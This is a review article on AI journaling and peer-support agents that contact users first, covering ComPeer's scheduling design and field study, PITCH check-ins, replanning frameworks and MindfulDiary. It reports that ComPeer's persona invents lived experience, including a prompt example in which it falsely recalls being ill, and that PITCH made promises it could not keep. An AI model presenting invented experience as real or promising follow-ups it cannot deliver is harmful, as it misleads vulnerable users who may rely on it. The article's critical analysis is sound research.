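# AI journaling and peer-support agents that contact users first: design, benefits and risks

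## What journaling and peer-support agents are, and what it means for one to write first

AI journaling and peer-support agents are chat programs that people use to look after their state of mind. A journaling agent asks questions that help someone write about their day, and often comments on what they wrote. A peer-support agent takes the role of a friend, or of someone who has been through the same thing, and talks over whatever the user brings up. Recent agents run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so they can answer almost anything a person types. Most wait for the user to start, but some write first, for example by sending a notification to ask how a job interview went or whether this evening would be a good time to write.

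Researchers have studied both journaling and peer support done without computers, and their results give a rough idea of what to expect from the automated versions.

### Journals and expressive writing

*Crafting a Personal Journaling Practice* (Lin, Hecht and colleagues, 2025) defines a journal as a collection of entries that record someone's experiences, thoughts, aspirations and ideas. In reflective journaling, the writer revisits events to work out what they meant. Lin and colleagues review earlier studies which found that people like paper for this because it is slow, which gives them time to think, relax and reminisce. They also report a concern that AI journaling may shape what writers think and feel while they are still working it out. A printed question in a notebook has some influence too, but it can't respond to what someone writes.

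The experimental case for writing about feelings goes back to a 1986 study by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall. It led to a procedure that psychologists call expressive writing. As *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* describes it, people write for 15 to 20 minutes on three consecutive days about their deepest thoughts and feelings on an important personal topic, without worrying about grammar. The comparison group usually writes about something neutral, according to *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing* (2018).

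The average benefit of the writing is small. Frattaroli's *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (2006) pooled 146 randomised studies and found an average correlation of r = .075 between doing the writing and doing better afterwards. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, the measure most trials use.

A later meta-analysis by Guo (2023), summarised in Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, included only trials with a follow-up. Its 31 trials had 4,012 participants who were healthy or had symptoms short of a diagnosis. Depression, anxiety and stress fell by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), but the improvement appeared at follow-up and not straight after the writing. Trials that spaced the sessions one to three days apart had better results than trials with longer gaps. Some other difference between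 the trials may explain this, but it hints that timing matters and that a reminder could help by getting the person to write again within three days instead of the following week.

Researchers disagree about whether expressive writing helps. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* counts three meta-analyses that found a benefit and three that found none. Writing about something painful can also make people feel worse for a while. Some of the studies behind *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* found more negative mood and less positive mood immediately afterwards. In one pandemic trial reviewed in *Effects of COVID-19 Mental Health Interventions Among Children, Adolescents, and Adults*, five sessions of expressive writing did no better than no intervention on any of 12 outcomes and significantly worse on three. The reviewers rated that trial at high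 risk of bias, so it is weak evidence on its own. In gentler variants, people write about happier subjects, such as gratitude or their best possible self. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) found 51 studies of these.

An agent that prompts someone to write about a hard experience may lower their mood that evening and bring a modest benefit some weeks later. A user who sat down to write chose to accept the lower mood for the later benefit, but one who got a notification may not have been thinking about the subject at all.

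### Peer support, and peers without a past

Peer support is help that people exchange because they share an experience, such as the same illness or the same kind of stress. Much of it is informal, but mental health services also employ peer workers, who draw on their own history of illness or of caring for someone ill. In *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health*, Cooper, Saunders and colleagues (2024) gathered 35 reviews of this paid work, covering 426 primary studies. Results were mixed. Some meta-analyses suggested that it eases depression, particularly around childbirth, and helps with recovery and with people's confidence in managing their lives, but nearly all the reviews were of low or critically low quality. Cooper and colleagues excluded peer-support "bots" because their definition requires a person with lived experience, so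 this evidence doesn't transfer to a program.

An AI peer has a persona, a character that its designers describe in the model's instructions. In *ComPeer*, for example, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave their agent the default persona of a computer-science student. Because the student is fictional, there are no real exam nerves for the user to recognise as like their own.

*When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares how other carers and three language models told to respond as a peer replied to posts by people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. First-person singular words ("I", "my") made up 4.2% of the carers' text, against 1.7% for one model and under 1% for the other two. The carers also wrote more about the past. In a close reading of a sample of replies, the researchers found seven kinds of personal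 story in the carers' replies, including warnings, accounts of grief, and stories showing that the poster's guilt was normal. The models' replies often served the same emotional purposes, but they could oversimplify the underlying experience or make one up, which Goel and colleagues call "synthetic lived experience".

*Collective Voice* (2025) presents a chatbot with the persona of someone who has recovered from an eating disorder. Its replies are meant to resonate with lived experience without misleading users about the fact that they are talking to an AI. This is harder when the agent writes first, because someone who opens an app has just seen what it is, while an unprompted message about a long day of lectures arrives on the same phone as messages from friends.

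### Ways of writing first

Chatbots were messaging users first before they ran on language models. In a 2017 randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, Woebot guided young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. It also sent prewritten encouragement and reminders at fixed times. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that fixed rules tend to offer help in the wrong context. A language model can find in yesterday's conversation that the user has an exam on Thursday, write a message about it and choose when to send it. Experiments are needed to test whether the time it chooses is any better than a fixed one.

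Researchers use the word "proactive" for two different things. One is preventive support, which is help that arrives before distress turns into illness. The other is proactive contact, which is a message the agent sends without the user writing first. A stress course that a student opens in the first week of term is preventive even if it never sends a message, while a nightly message to someone already in treatment for depression is proactive contact but comes too late to be preventive. A trial that shows a benefit from "proactive" support in the preventive sense may therefore provide no evidence on whether an agent should write first.

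Proactive contact varies in how much the system decides. In the simplest form, a fixed schedule, the user or the designer sets a time and the message goes out regardless of what has happened. For example, the agent might write every evening at nine, "How was today? Take five minutes to write about it."

An agent can also write first when an event triggers a rule. Its designers decide in advance which events it should detect and how it should respond. For example, if a phone records three short nights of sleep in a row, the agent might send the message "You've slept less than usual this week. Do you want to write about what's keeping you up?" This relies on passive sensing, the collection of data such as sleep, movement or phone use without the user entering anything. Health researchers use the term "just-in-time adaptive intervention" for a program that uses current data to decide whether,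 when and how to prompt someone.

In designs that give the model the most freedom, it chooses when to write. If a user mentions on Monday that they have a statistics exam on Thursday morning, the model might write on Thursday afternoon, "Your statistics exam was this morning. How did it go?", even though nobody wrote a rule about exams. *Proactive AI* (2026) goes further. After both sides have said goodbye, a component called the dialogue pacemaker gives the model another chance to speak, and the model can start a new exchange without new input from the user or an agreed follow-up.

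*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take the initiative, counts an agent as proactive only if it has a real option of staying silent. The nine o'clock message would not qualify, because a preset timer starts the contact but decides nothing. This test is useful for describing how a system works, but to the user both kinds of message are equally unrequested.

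The survey by Tang and colleagues also describes how an agent should decide whether to write. At each moment the agent can stay silent, ask something, offer help or act. It should break its silence only when the expected benefit, including to the user's long-term interests, outweighs the downsides of interrupting, asking and acting by more than the value of waiting. Waiting has some value because the agent may learn more. The agent cannot observe how much the person needs help or whether this is a bad moment, so it has to infer both. Tang and colleagues say it must never infer permission. On that view, someone who answers a message at midnight has not agreed to get more of them.

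An agent can detect an event correctly and still infer the wrong cause. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an older person who misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects, or have decided not to take it, and another reminder suits only the first case. It is at least as hard to tell why a user has stopped writing in a journal. They might be getting worse, be on holiday, or have had enough of the app.

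### Vulnerable users and vulnerable moments

A vulnerable user is someone at raised risk of harm from talking with an agent, for example because of mental illness, suicidal thoughts, isolation or youth. Ding and colleagues write that long-term use of a personal agent may cause harms including dependence, manipulation and the agent taking the place of other people, and that minors and vulnerable users are most at risk.

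A company can screen out users who are vulnerable because of their age, more or less, when they sign up. But much other vulnerability comes and goes, so a sign-up check can miss it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*, note that acute distress, burnout or overload can drain a person's ability to plan and concentrate. In these "vulnerable moments", as they call them, typing long reflections or reading long replies becomes another burden. A student can pass every check in September and be in that state for a week in November.

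The disagreement about whether an agent should write first is mainly about people having a bad week. They may be the least likely to open the app, so an agent that waits could miss them. But an agent that reaches out has to judge their state before they have said anything, often with nothing more recent to go on than last week's conversation.

### The research up to mid-2026

The same paper by Liu, Li and colleagues, from October 2026, is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have built and tested without pooling the effects. It covers tools based on language models that help people track, reflect on or manage their moods and stress. The reviewers searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Scopus and PubMed for work from January 2020 to June 2026. They got 2,155 records, removed 248 duplicates, read 93 papers in full and kept 45. Each paper had to report a study with users, and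 the language model had to be central to the tool. The search did not cover commercial products or preprints.

The field is very new. Of the 45 papers, only seven appeared before 2025, with 25 in 2025 and 13 in the first half of 2026. The models used also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o and closely related models were the most common choice, and only one study used GPT-5.

Thirteen of the 45 systems support journaling. Five guide the writing with questions or feedback, three turn entries into pictures, three compose entries from data the user already produces, and two organise memories into linked maps. Text is the main input throughout. Only two of the 45 systems, MindScape and Personal Data Probe, use what the reviewers class as passive behavioural data, such as location, step counts and screen time. MindScape is a journaling app for students, and Personal Data Probe turns personal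 logs into images. AutoJournaling, which drafts diary entries from a continuous stream of phone screenshots, could also count under a looser definition, but the reviewers class its input as visual data. Its test ran for five days with three people.

Most participants were young, and many were at universities. Of the 35 studies that reported ages, 33 involved adults between 18 and 40, and 17 of those involved people aged 18 to 25. One study involved adolescents, and one involved two older adults. In 32 of the 45 studies, participants came from the general population and had no particular mental health problem. Only three studies recruited people the reviewers class as subclinical or at risk. There is therefore the least evidence about the people an unrequested message might help or hurt most.

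The review sorts systems by their data, their type and the methods of study, but not by whether the agent or the user starts the conversation. This leaves open what writing first adds to an agent that would otherwise wait, and the case for these agents depends on the answer. A trial could isolate the effect by randomly assigning people to two versions of an agent that differ only in whether it writes first. A comparison with a waitlist control, a group that gets the program only after the trial ends, can't isolate it, because any gain might come from the journaling or the conversation. Counting replies isn't enough either, since a notification can bring people back to an app without helping them.

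The test would also have to be large. If having the agent write first added as much benefit as expressive writing does on average, about 0.15 standard deviations, a trial would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Four of the 45 studies in the review had more than 100 participants in total.

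## Peer-support agents that write first: how they work and what small field studies found

To isolate the effect of writing first, Liu and colleagues randomly gave 24 stressed students either ComPeer, the agent with the computer-science student persona, or a version of it that could only reply, and followed them for a week. Twelve people per group is far too few to detect a benefit as small as that of expressive writing. The study is still useful because Liu and colleagues published the agent's rules and prompts along with the results, so readers can work out why it wrote when it did. Such studies are also rare. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared six emotional-support systems that people had used for weeks and listed only ComPeer as proactive.

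### How ComPeer decides when to write

ComPeer runs on GPT-4 and sends text messages through QQ, a Chinese messaging app. It stores every exchange with the user and includes up to 20 of the latest messages in the model's prompt. It turns older exchanges into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. When the user writes, it fetches up to three old exchanges whose vectors are most similar to that of the new message.

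Once the user has sent nothing for five minutes, the program treats that round of conversation as finished and runs its event detector, a prompt that tells GPT-4 to look for a physical complaint, negative feeling, challenge or plan that might call for support. The model writes a one-line description of the event and picks a time to bring it up. In one of the prompt's examples, a user mentions at 4:25 pm that they feel tired and may have caught a cold, and the right output is to ask about it at 8:30 pm. Another example, in which the user had delicious noodles for breakfast, should produce no event. The time must be later the same day because, in trials, the models often failed to choose a sensible time on the days after.

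Any follow-up on a later day depends on a reflection step at midnight. GPT-4 reads the previous day's conversations and answers whether the user feels bad about something, whether they are facing a difficulty, and what they plan to do the next day. The model then uses these answers, the date, the weather and the persona to produce a timetable for the new day. So if a student mentions on Monday that they have an exam on Thursday, the agent will probably message them about it on Thursday only if the exam comes up again on Wednesday.

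The timetable mixes the user's concerns with the persona's own activities. In Liu and colleagues' example, the persona has breakfast at 8:00, asks about the user's presentation at 9:00, discusses computer vision with a teacher at 11:00 and reads science fiction at 20:00. Each entry can prompt a message. During the day, the program adds any events that the event detector finds.

When an entry comes due, the program decides whether to send a message. GPT-4 gives the event an importance score from 0 to 1, and the program draws a random number in the same range. It sends the message only if the score is higher than the random number, so an event that scores 0.6 has a 60% chance of prompting a message. If the user hasn't answered the last proactive message, the program sends no others for three hours.

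If the event gets through, one prompt picks a support strategy, such as asking a question, reassuring the user or disclosing something about the persona, and another prompt writes the message. Replies have a separate prompt because the model confused its roles when a single prompt covered both jobs. ComPeer's reply prompt includes the conversation history and the old exchanges that the program fetched. The prompt for proactive messages includes only the persona, the strategy and the one-line event, so it contains nothing that would reveal whether the event detector misread the conversation.

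Much of this design came from testers' complaints. Liu and colleagues designed the agent with five experienced users of role-playing chatbots and three psychology students. An early version wrote at fixed intervals, such as every two hours, and one tester compared it to a timer. The next version wrote whenever an event came due, an average of 6.6 messages a day. One tester found it exhausting to check and answer so many. Another put off answering a message that wasn't urgent and got annoyed when the next one arrived half an hour later. The team then added the importance score, and one of the psychology students suggested the pause. In the study that followed, participants got an average of 2.4 messages a day.

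### A worked example

Suppose ComPeer has scheduled three events for a student. At noon the persona has lunch, which scores 0.2. At one o'clock the student plans to finish some coursework, which scores 0.4. At two o'clock, a message about the exam the student has just failed scores 0.9.

Without the pause rule, the program would send an average of 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.5 messages. It drops the exam message one time in ten. About half of those times (5.2% of all such days), the student still gets a message about lunch or coursework. If an event with a score of 0.9 came up every day for a week, the program would have a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of dropping it at least once.

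Liu and colleagues chose a lottery so that minor events would sometimes be sent. They could have kept that feature and still made sure that important events were sent, for instance by always sending events that score above 0.8 and using the lottery for the rest. In this example, the expected number of messages would rise only from 1.5 to 1.6.

The pause rule makes the problem worse for some users. If the student feels too low to answer anyone, a lunch message sent at noon blocks all others until three. If the program drops the lunch message but sends the coursework message at one, all others are blocked until four. The exam message gets through only if the program drops both earlier messages and then sends this one, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 43%. A student who answers every message promptly still has a 90% chance of getting it. The pause would not have blocked an exam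 message at noon, but Liu and colleagues describe no exception that lets an important event through during a pause.

### What an unanswered message means

An unanswered message, like a gap in a journal, is hard to interpret. The user may be annoyed, in which case it's right to write less, or they may be getting worse, in which case the pause reduces contact at a bad time, although it isn't clear that more messages would help. The last conversation would give some indication, because silence after a chat about failing a year is more worrying than silence after a chat about basketball. But ComPeer's pause rule doesn't depend on what was discussed, so it treats both cases the same way.

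The rule also causes problems when people reply. Some participants asked ComPeer to write less while they were busy. ComPeer counted the request as a reply, so it didn't start the three-hour pause that ignoring a message could trigger, and the next planned message arrived anyway. Liu and colleagues recommend that future versions adjust to the content of replies.

Other developers instead treat a user's silence as a reason to consider writing. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of 12 open-source projects, including companions, assistants and components for building them, without running them. In Miru, a companion app, a long silence or an unanswered message is a reason to send a light greeting. According to Miru's prompt, silence may signal restraint and a long absence may signal coldness. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat runs the model after a set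 period of silence to decide whether to write. It sends the model's output to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for "no action", so a formatting mistake is enough to trigger a message.

Companies that run such agents also have to choose a rule for follow-ups. Meta, for example, limits those its chatbots send. Liu and colleagues don't report why participants left ComPeer's messages unanswered, so their study can't show which rule is right.

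### The one-week comparison

The 24 participants were aged 18 to 25 and came from three universities. They had recently been stressed, mostly by coursework and exams, and averaged 23.6 out of 40 on a standard stress questionnaire. The study was meant for people without a diagnosed mental illness. Everyone had to chat with their agent at least once a day and fill in a questionnaire every evening. The reply-only agent had the same memory and wrote its replies the same way, but had no event detector, reflection step or schedule.

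| Measure | ComPeer | Reply-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stress score (0–40), before and after | 24.5 → 19.8 | 23.5 → 17.2 |
| "I feel relieved when I talk to the CA" (1–7): average, change per day | 4.77, +0.12 | 4.77, −0.02 |
| The agent's advice is important to me: average, change per day | 4.15, +0.13 | 4.10, +0.01 |
| The agent helps me out of difficulties: average, change per day | 5.63, −0.15 | 5.18, −0.02 |
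| Rounds of conversation per person in the week | 19.8 | 10.6 |

("CA" stands for conversational agent.)

Stress fell by 4.7 points with ComPeer and by 6.4 points with the agent that never wrote first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had no group without an agent, so it is unclear whether either agent caused any of the fall. People who join a study because they are stressed are often less stressed a week later anyway, for example because an exam is over.

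The evening ratings are harder to interpret. Averaged over the week, none of the 11 ratings differed significantly between the groups after Liu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the trends did differ. Ratings of relief rose by about 0.7 points from the first day to the seventh with ComPeer and fell slightly with the reply-only agent. Ratings of the agent's advice also rose. But ratings of how much the agent helped with difficulties fell by about 0.9 points with ComPeer, much faster than in the other group. Ratings of how much the agent cared rose with the reply-only agent and stayed roughly flat with ComPeer. Liu and colleagues call that last difference significant in the text, but their table gives a p-value of 0.074. They suggest that people got used to unrequested support, and one participant said he had come to take it for granted.

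All of these trends are less certain than they look. Most of the published test statistics match those from an analysis of just the 14 daily group averages, seven for each agent. Such an analysis ignores how much the 12 people within a group differ from one another, so a couple of unusual participants could produce a "significant" trend.

The effect on conversation was much clearer. Participants with ComPeer had nearly twice as many rounds of conversation as the other group, and they talked about their worries significantly more often. The agent started about 12 of their 20 rounds. They started fewer themselves than the other group (7.8 against 10.6), so ComPeer's messages may have replaced some chats that the students would otherwise have started. In this study, more talking did not come with a larger fall in stress.

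Liu and colleagues summarise the results more favourably, concluding that ComPeer "can better help users manage their stress over time" than the reply-only agent. The rise in relief partly supports this, but relief was measured by a single question about how talking to the agent feels. ComPeer had no advantage on the stress questionnaire, which they also used to measure stress management.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) overstates the study's findings when it says ComPeer showed that "timing matters more than content quality". Liu and colleagues report no such result, and their study couldn't have produced one because they didn't test the same messages at different times. Testing the effect of timing would take an experiment that varies timing alone, as researchers have done with reminders.

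In the second week, all 24 participants used the full ComPeer. There was no longer a comparison group, so the results from that week are only impressions. Three people who had switched from the reply-only agent said ComPeer's unrequested advice eased their stress, and one of them had taken up its suggestion to meditate. Three of the people who switched felt pressure from its accounts of its own achievements. Five said they chatted more at first and then less, and one of them blamed repetitive messages. Part of the repetition came from the event detector. If a student mentioned the same worry in the morning and again in the afternoon, the detector could schedule two messages about it. In a third week, Liu and colleagues left the agent running without telling anyone to use it, and 16 of the 24 kept using it for two to seven days.

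Use can stay high without much proactive contact. Quan and colleagues gave 19 people an agent called PAIR for 14 days. Users completed 1,093 sessions, or about four per person per day. They started most of these themselves, by describing something that had just happened. Their ratings of how helpful the conversations were rose over time, as the relief ratings did with ComPeer. Diary studies ask people to take part often, so these numbers are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the ratings show that people can come to value an agent more over two weeks even if it mostly waits for them to write first.

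### Which messages people liked

ComPeer sent 202 messages in the first week. In 124 of them, it described events in its persona's day, such as breakfast, a seminar or a trip to karaoke with friends. In the other 78, it asked about the user's mood, health, work or studies.

Participants rated their satisfaction with the messages from 1 to 7. Messages that showed care for the user averaged 5.60, compared with 4.95 for messages about the persona's life, but the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.091). Questions about how the user was feeling scored highest, at 5.73, and one participant was touched when the agent asked whether her illness had eased. Messages about the persona's leisure activities scored lowest, at 4.86.

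The interviews were consistent with this. Four people found the leisure messages annoying at times, including one who kept getting invitations to play basketball, which he dislikes. Five found the reports of daily routine mechanical. Three said that messages sometimes disturbed them, including one who received a message about the agent's lunch while he was in the middle of an experiment.

The less popular kind made up 61% of the messages, even though the importance score was meant to favour the user's concerns. This is probably because the nightly timetable contains many small events from the persona's day. Each is unlikely to trigger a message, but ten events that score 0.2 produce two messages on average, as many as two events that are certain to trigger one.

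### The persona's invented life

ComPeer's default persona is Jun Zheng, a fictional 21-year-old from a remote town who felt overwhelmed by the maths in his degree and took up meditation and hiking to steady himself. In his invented backstory, he is also the user's classmate, and the two met at a programming competition. The prompt for proactive messages includes an example reply to a user with a fever, in which the persona falsely recalls feeling unwell a few days ago and getting better after some sleep.

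There is a reasonable case for the persona's fictional life. Four of the people who helped design ComPeer wanted it to share experiences and thoughts, and one said this would make it feel alive. Liu and colleagues also cite research on how people become closer when both disclose things about themselves. In the study, six participants said that the persona's routines made them feel accompanied, and seven said that its leisure activities drew them into conversation. A stressed student may find it easier to answer "I'm stuck on my homework, how about you?" than a direct question about their mood. The participants had also helped to set up the persona, so they knew it was fictional and in that sense were not deceived.

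Feng and colleagues found that people can fully understand how an AI companion works and still care about the character. They interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described theirs as romantic partners. One had set up the timer that woke her agent. Once, it woke and looked up the website of a school she had mentioned regretting not attending, and she was very moved. In her view, "waking him up was programmed", but what he did next was his own decision. This supports the idea that informed adults can enjoy the fiction. It also means that telling users they are talking to an AI won't necessarily make them less attached to it.

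The main problem is that people treat a peer's story as evidence. If a classmate had a terrible first year and then recovered, that is some reason to think you might recover too. Jun Zheng's recovery gives you no such reason, because it never happened. Still, one participant said that ComPeer's exam tips, "based on its experiences", made her feel it had put itself in her place. Someone with a fever might decide to sleep it off because the persona said that had worked. The invented stories can also hurt users. Three participants felt more anxious when the agent described how hard it was working, so they were comparing themselves unfavourably with a student who doesn't exist. Goel and colleagues found the same "synthetic lived experience" in replies to carers, but here the agent offers it without the user having asked anything.

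An invented life also means the agent always has a reason to write. Feng and colleagues found that assistants generally needed a useful reason to contact the user, such as a task to follow up, while companions could write for the sake of the relationship. They note that an unhelpful reminder is easy to dismiss, but dismissing a "thinking of you" message may feel like rejecting someone.

Some agents have real activities they could talk about, such as the one that looked up the school's website. In another companion, called pulse, a timer starts the model and offers it a choice of exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting, and the program saves a note for later. An agent that read about the user's old school that afternoon can truthfully say so, but if it describes a restful afternoon, it is making that up.

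Participants seem to have liked questions about their own lives best, and the agent can ask those without an invented biography. Judging by the ratings alone, ComPeer would have lost very little by leaving out the persona's stories, such as the one about karaoke. But both versions of the agent had a persona, so the study can't show how much of the feeling of company would remain without those stories.

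### PITCH: check-ins at times the user chose

PITCH, a work coach, uses a simpler method of timing its messages, which is to let the user choose the times beforehand. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied 12 graduate students who used it for 14 days in October 2024. Each participant chose one time in the morning and one in the evening. In the morning, PITCH opened a chat on Slack, a workplace messaging app, and asked about the day's plans. In the evening, it asked how those plans had gone, with the morning's conversation included in its prompt. Its messages were limited to 30 words.

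Each participant used two versions, one per week, in random order. One had the same general goal every day. The other rotated through specific goals, such as mindfulness or uninterrupted work. *PITCH* (2024), the team's design plan, proposed this rotation to keep people engaged. Both versions wrote to the user first, so the study can't show what the check-ins added. Its 336 recorded conversations do show in detail how people respond when an agent repeatedly contacts them.

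PITCH sometimes worked well. When one student had no time for a mindfulness break before a meeting, it suggested a few deep breaths between meetings instead, and that evening the student reported feeling calmer and more in control. Five of the 12 participants also wrote to PITCH outside the scheduled chats to report their progress. One listed the errands they had finished and added "having lunch now", which gave the paper its title. PITCH's published messages contain no stories about a life of its own, so people can apparently treat an agent as company even if it tells no such stories.

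Other conversations went badly because PITCH stuck to its goal. On a day when the goal was uninterrupted work, a student told it they had a migraine. It said it was sorry and suggested setting aside time for focused work later. The student said they would start when they felt better, and PITCH asked for one to two hours "immediately after you feel better to maximize productivity". When that didn't suit the student, it proposed a session after class, which they declined. On another evening, a student wrote that coursework was torturing them, and PITCH asked whether they had managed tasks 5, 6 and 7. The student said they were too busy to chat and left soon afterwards.

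Both students had chosen when PITCH would write, but a time picked during sign-up can still fall in the middle of a migraine two weeks later. The agent then has to change course when it learns how the user is. PITCH had the information to do this in both conversations, but mostly carried on with its plan. Rotating the goals seems to have made this problem more common. Participants refused a suggestion in 3.7% of their turns with the rotating version and 1.2% with the other version. They also accepted suggestions more often with the rotating version (10.5% against 6.6%), so the variety had some benefit.

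PITCH also made promises it couldn't keep. One student asked it to remind them the next day about a database course, and it agreed. The next day, the student remembered only that there had been a task and asked what it was. PITCH replied that they hadn't mentioned one, because it kept no memory from one day to the next. Four of the 12 participants had false expectations of this kind. A coach's broken promise means a forgotten errand, but it would matter more if a peer-support agent promised to check on someone after a bad night and then didn't.

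In 109 of the 336 conversations, the participant left the last message unanswered. Abbas and colleagues count this as uncooperative behaviour, but PITCH always replied, even to a goodbye, so participants could only end such a chat by not answering. When one student said "bye", it wished them a fantastic day, and when they said "bye" again, it sent another farewell. A program that looks for unanswered messages, as ComPeer's pause rule does, would have trouble distinguishing the end of a chat from annoyance or distress.

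### Agents that revise their own plans

A planned message can also become outdated before it is sent. Suppose a user tells ComPeer in the morning about an interview at three o'clock, and the event detector schedules an encouraging message for half past two. At noon the user writes that the company has cancelled the interview. The detector may add a new event, but Liu and colleagues describe no step that removes the old one, and the prompt used to write the encouraging message doesn't include the noon conversation.

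The framework in *Proactive AI* is designed to prevent this. It keeps a queue of two types of possible later actions. A "send" entry holds a finished message for the near future. A "reconsider" entry holds only a time and a purpose, and the model decides at that time whether to write and what to say. The model makes a new plan from the latest conversation whenever the user sends a message, an entry comes due or the dialogue pacemaker wakes it. It must carry out, change, postpone or cancel every entry that has come due. If the user writes while the model is still planning, the program discards the plan and starts again. The model would therefore receive the news of the cancelled interview before the program could send the encouragement.

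Because a model that can always choose silence might never write again, the framework has an optional setting that lets the user limit how long the agent stays quiet. Once the deadline has passed, and as long as rules such as quiet hours allow contact, the next valid plan must include a message. If a plan fails, the obligation stays in place. At that point, the agent no longer has the real option of silence that Tang and colleagues require of a proactive agent. Someone who turned the setting on and has since lost interest will get a message that the model might otherwise have chosen not to send.

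It also matters whether ordinary code or the model makes the final decision. *Proactive AI* leaves relevance, wording and tone to the model and uses fixed code for timing, permissions and delivery. The agents that Feng and colleagues inspected vary. The assistant Sentient has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another, GAIA, has a prompt that tells the model not to notify the user if a background task starts by mistake, but no code enforces this. GAIA's prompt also tells the model not to repeat offers that the user has declined, whereas the companion N.E.K.O. has a built-in delay that gets longer when someone turns down a game. Users can't tell from the conversation which kind of rule applies, and will find out only when the model ignores an instruction.

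Better information about the user's day could also improve the timing. *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025) explored how eight students with at least moderate stress would want a language model to use their calendars, through a week of daily support texts. A calendar would show that the student who got ComPeer's lunch message had an experiment at noon, but it wouldn't show unplanned problems such as a migraine.

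Nobody has yet shown that replanning helps users. *Proactive AI* includes a working prototype and an illustrative conversation, but no user study. In the conversation, a user asks for space after a cancelled interview, and the agent stays quiet that evening and checks in two days later. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) lists new benchmarks for proactive agents, including one that tests when they step in during recorded workflows. Recordings can help show whether an agent would interrupt at a sensible point in a task, but not how the message would affect the person receiving it.

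Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* that researchers should judge the decision to step in separately from the quality of what the agent writes, since a correct response can still come at the wrong time. They also suggest giving agents an interruption budget and having them explain "why now". For each message about the user, ComPeer already stores the reason in its one-line event. If the message included that reason, for example "You said this morning that your interview was at three", a user whose interview had been cancelled could see the mistake at once and correct it.

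## Journaling agents: adaptive prompts, feedback and phone data in field studies

Journaling agents mostly start a session when the user chooses or at a scheduled time. Their designers have concentrated on which question to ask next and what feedback to give once someone starts writing. Agents that contact users first need the same design work, because a well-timed notification can still open with a bad question.

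### One entry, several responses

Suppose a student writes, "Said no to dinner with my flatmates again. Told them I had work. Watched videos until one."

Fixed prompts stay the same whatever the student writes. *Monitoring students' well-being through journal analysis* (Schmitt, Schlicher and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to ask 100 German students every evening for two weeks about the high and low points of their day, how these made them feel, and why. An entry about flatmates would get no response.

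An adaptive prompt is a question the program generates from what the user has written or from data about them. Here it might be, "You told your flatmates you had work. What did you want to do instead?" This adds no claim about the student, but it directs their attention to the excuse and away from the word "again", which may matter more.

An interpretive comment goes further and suggests a motive: "It sounds as if you're avoiding your flatmates because you're afraid they'll judge you." The entry doesn't mention fear, and the student might instead be short of money or tired of the flatmates' cooking. If the student accepts the explanation anyway, they may see their next quiet evening as another sign of anxiety.

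Agents can also summarise an entry, link it to earlier ones or reframe it. A summary might read "I avoided my flatmates tonight", which is harsher than what the student wrote. A link might point out that they also stayed in before their last exam. A reframing might suggest that they needed a quiet evening. Any of these could help, but the program has only three sentences to work from. Schmitt and colleagues are more cautious and will give students feedback only once, at the end, based solely on their questionnaire answers. They are excluding automated analysis of the entries from the feedback because it might misinform people.

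Other designers let the model ask whatever seems relevant. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, ExploreSelf, which generates questions as people reflect on a personal problem. ExploreSelf's users valued the flexible guidance. People with a serious illness may need tighter limits on what the model asks.

### MindfulDiary: a journal for psychiatric patients

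Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive questions with people in treatment for depression. Their phone app, MindfulDiary, lets patients journal through a conversation instead of starting from a blank page. Clinicians had told them that such patients often write very little. On one ward, patients with paper diaries would write something like "I just felt bad today" and leave out a big argument with another patient.

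The app runs GPT-4 twice for every message the patient sends. The first run reads the conversation so far, summarises it and recommends a stage. The second run writes the reply, using only the instructions for that stage, the summary and the last six messages. Kim and colleagues split the work this way because models tend to miss some instructions in a long prompt.

A session starts with small talk about the day to build rapport. In the exploration stage, the agent mixes open questions about feelings with narrower ones about what happened. In the wrap-up stage, the patient can add anything they haven't said. If the patient mentions suicide or self-harm, the agent switches to a separate stage, where it acknowledges the distress and asks how severe the thoughts are. If the patient describes intense feelings or specific plans, the agent urges them to contact a hospital or helpline. After three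 exchanges, the app turns the conversation into a diary entry, which the patient can edit.

As a safety check before each journaling session, the patient fills in a version of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and answers a question about recent self-harm or suicide attempts. If they report at least moderate suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, the app offers calming material instead of the journal and alerts a psychiatrist. This gets a human involved quickly, but it also prevents patients who answer honestly from writing on their worst days, and some may learn to answer less honestly.

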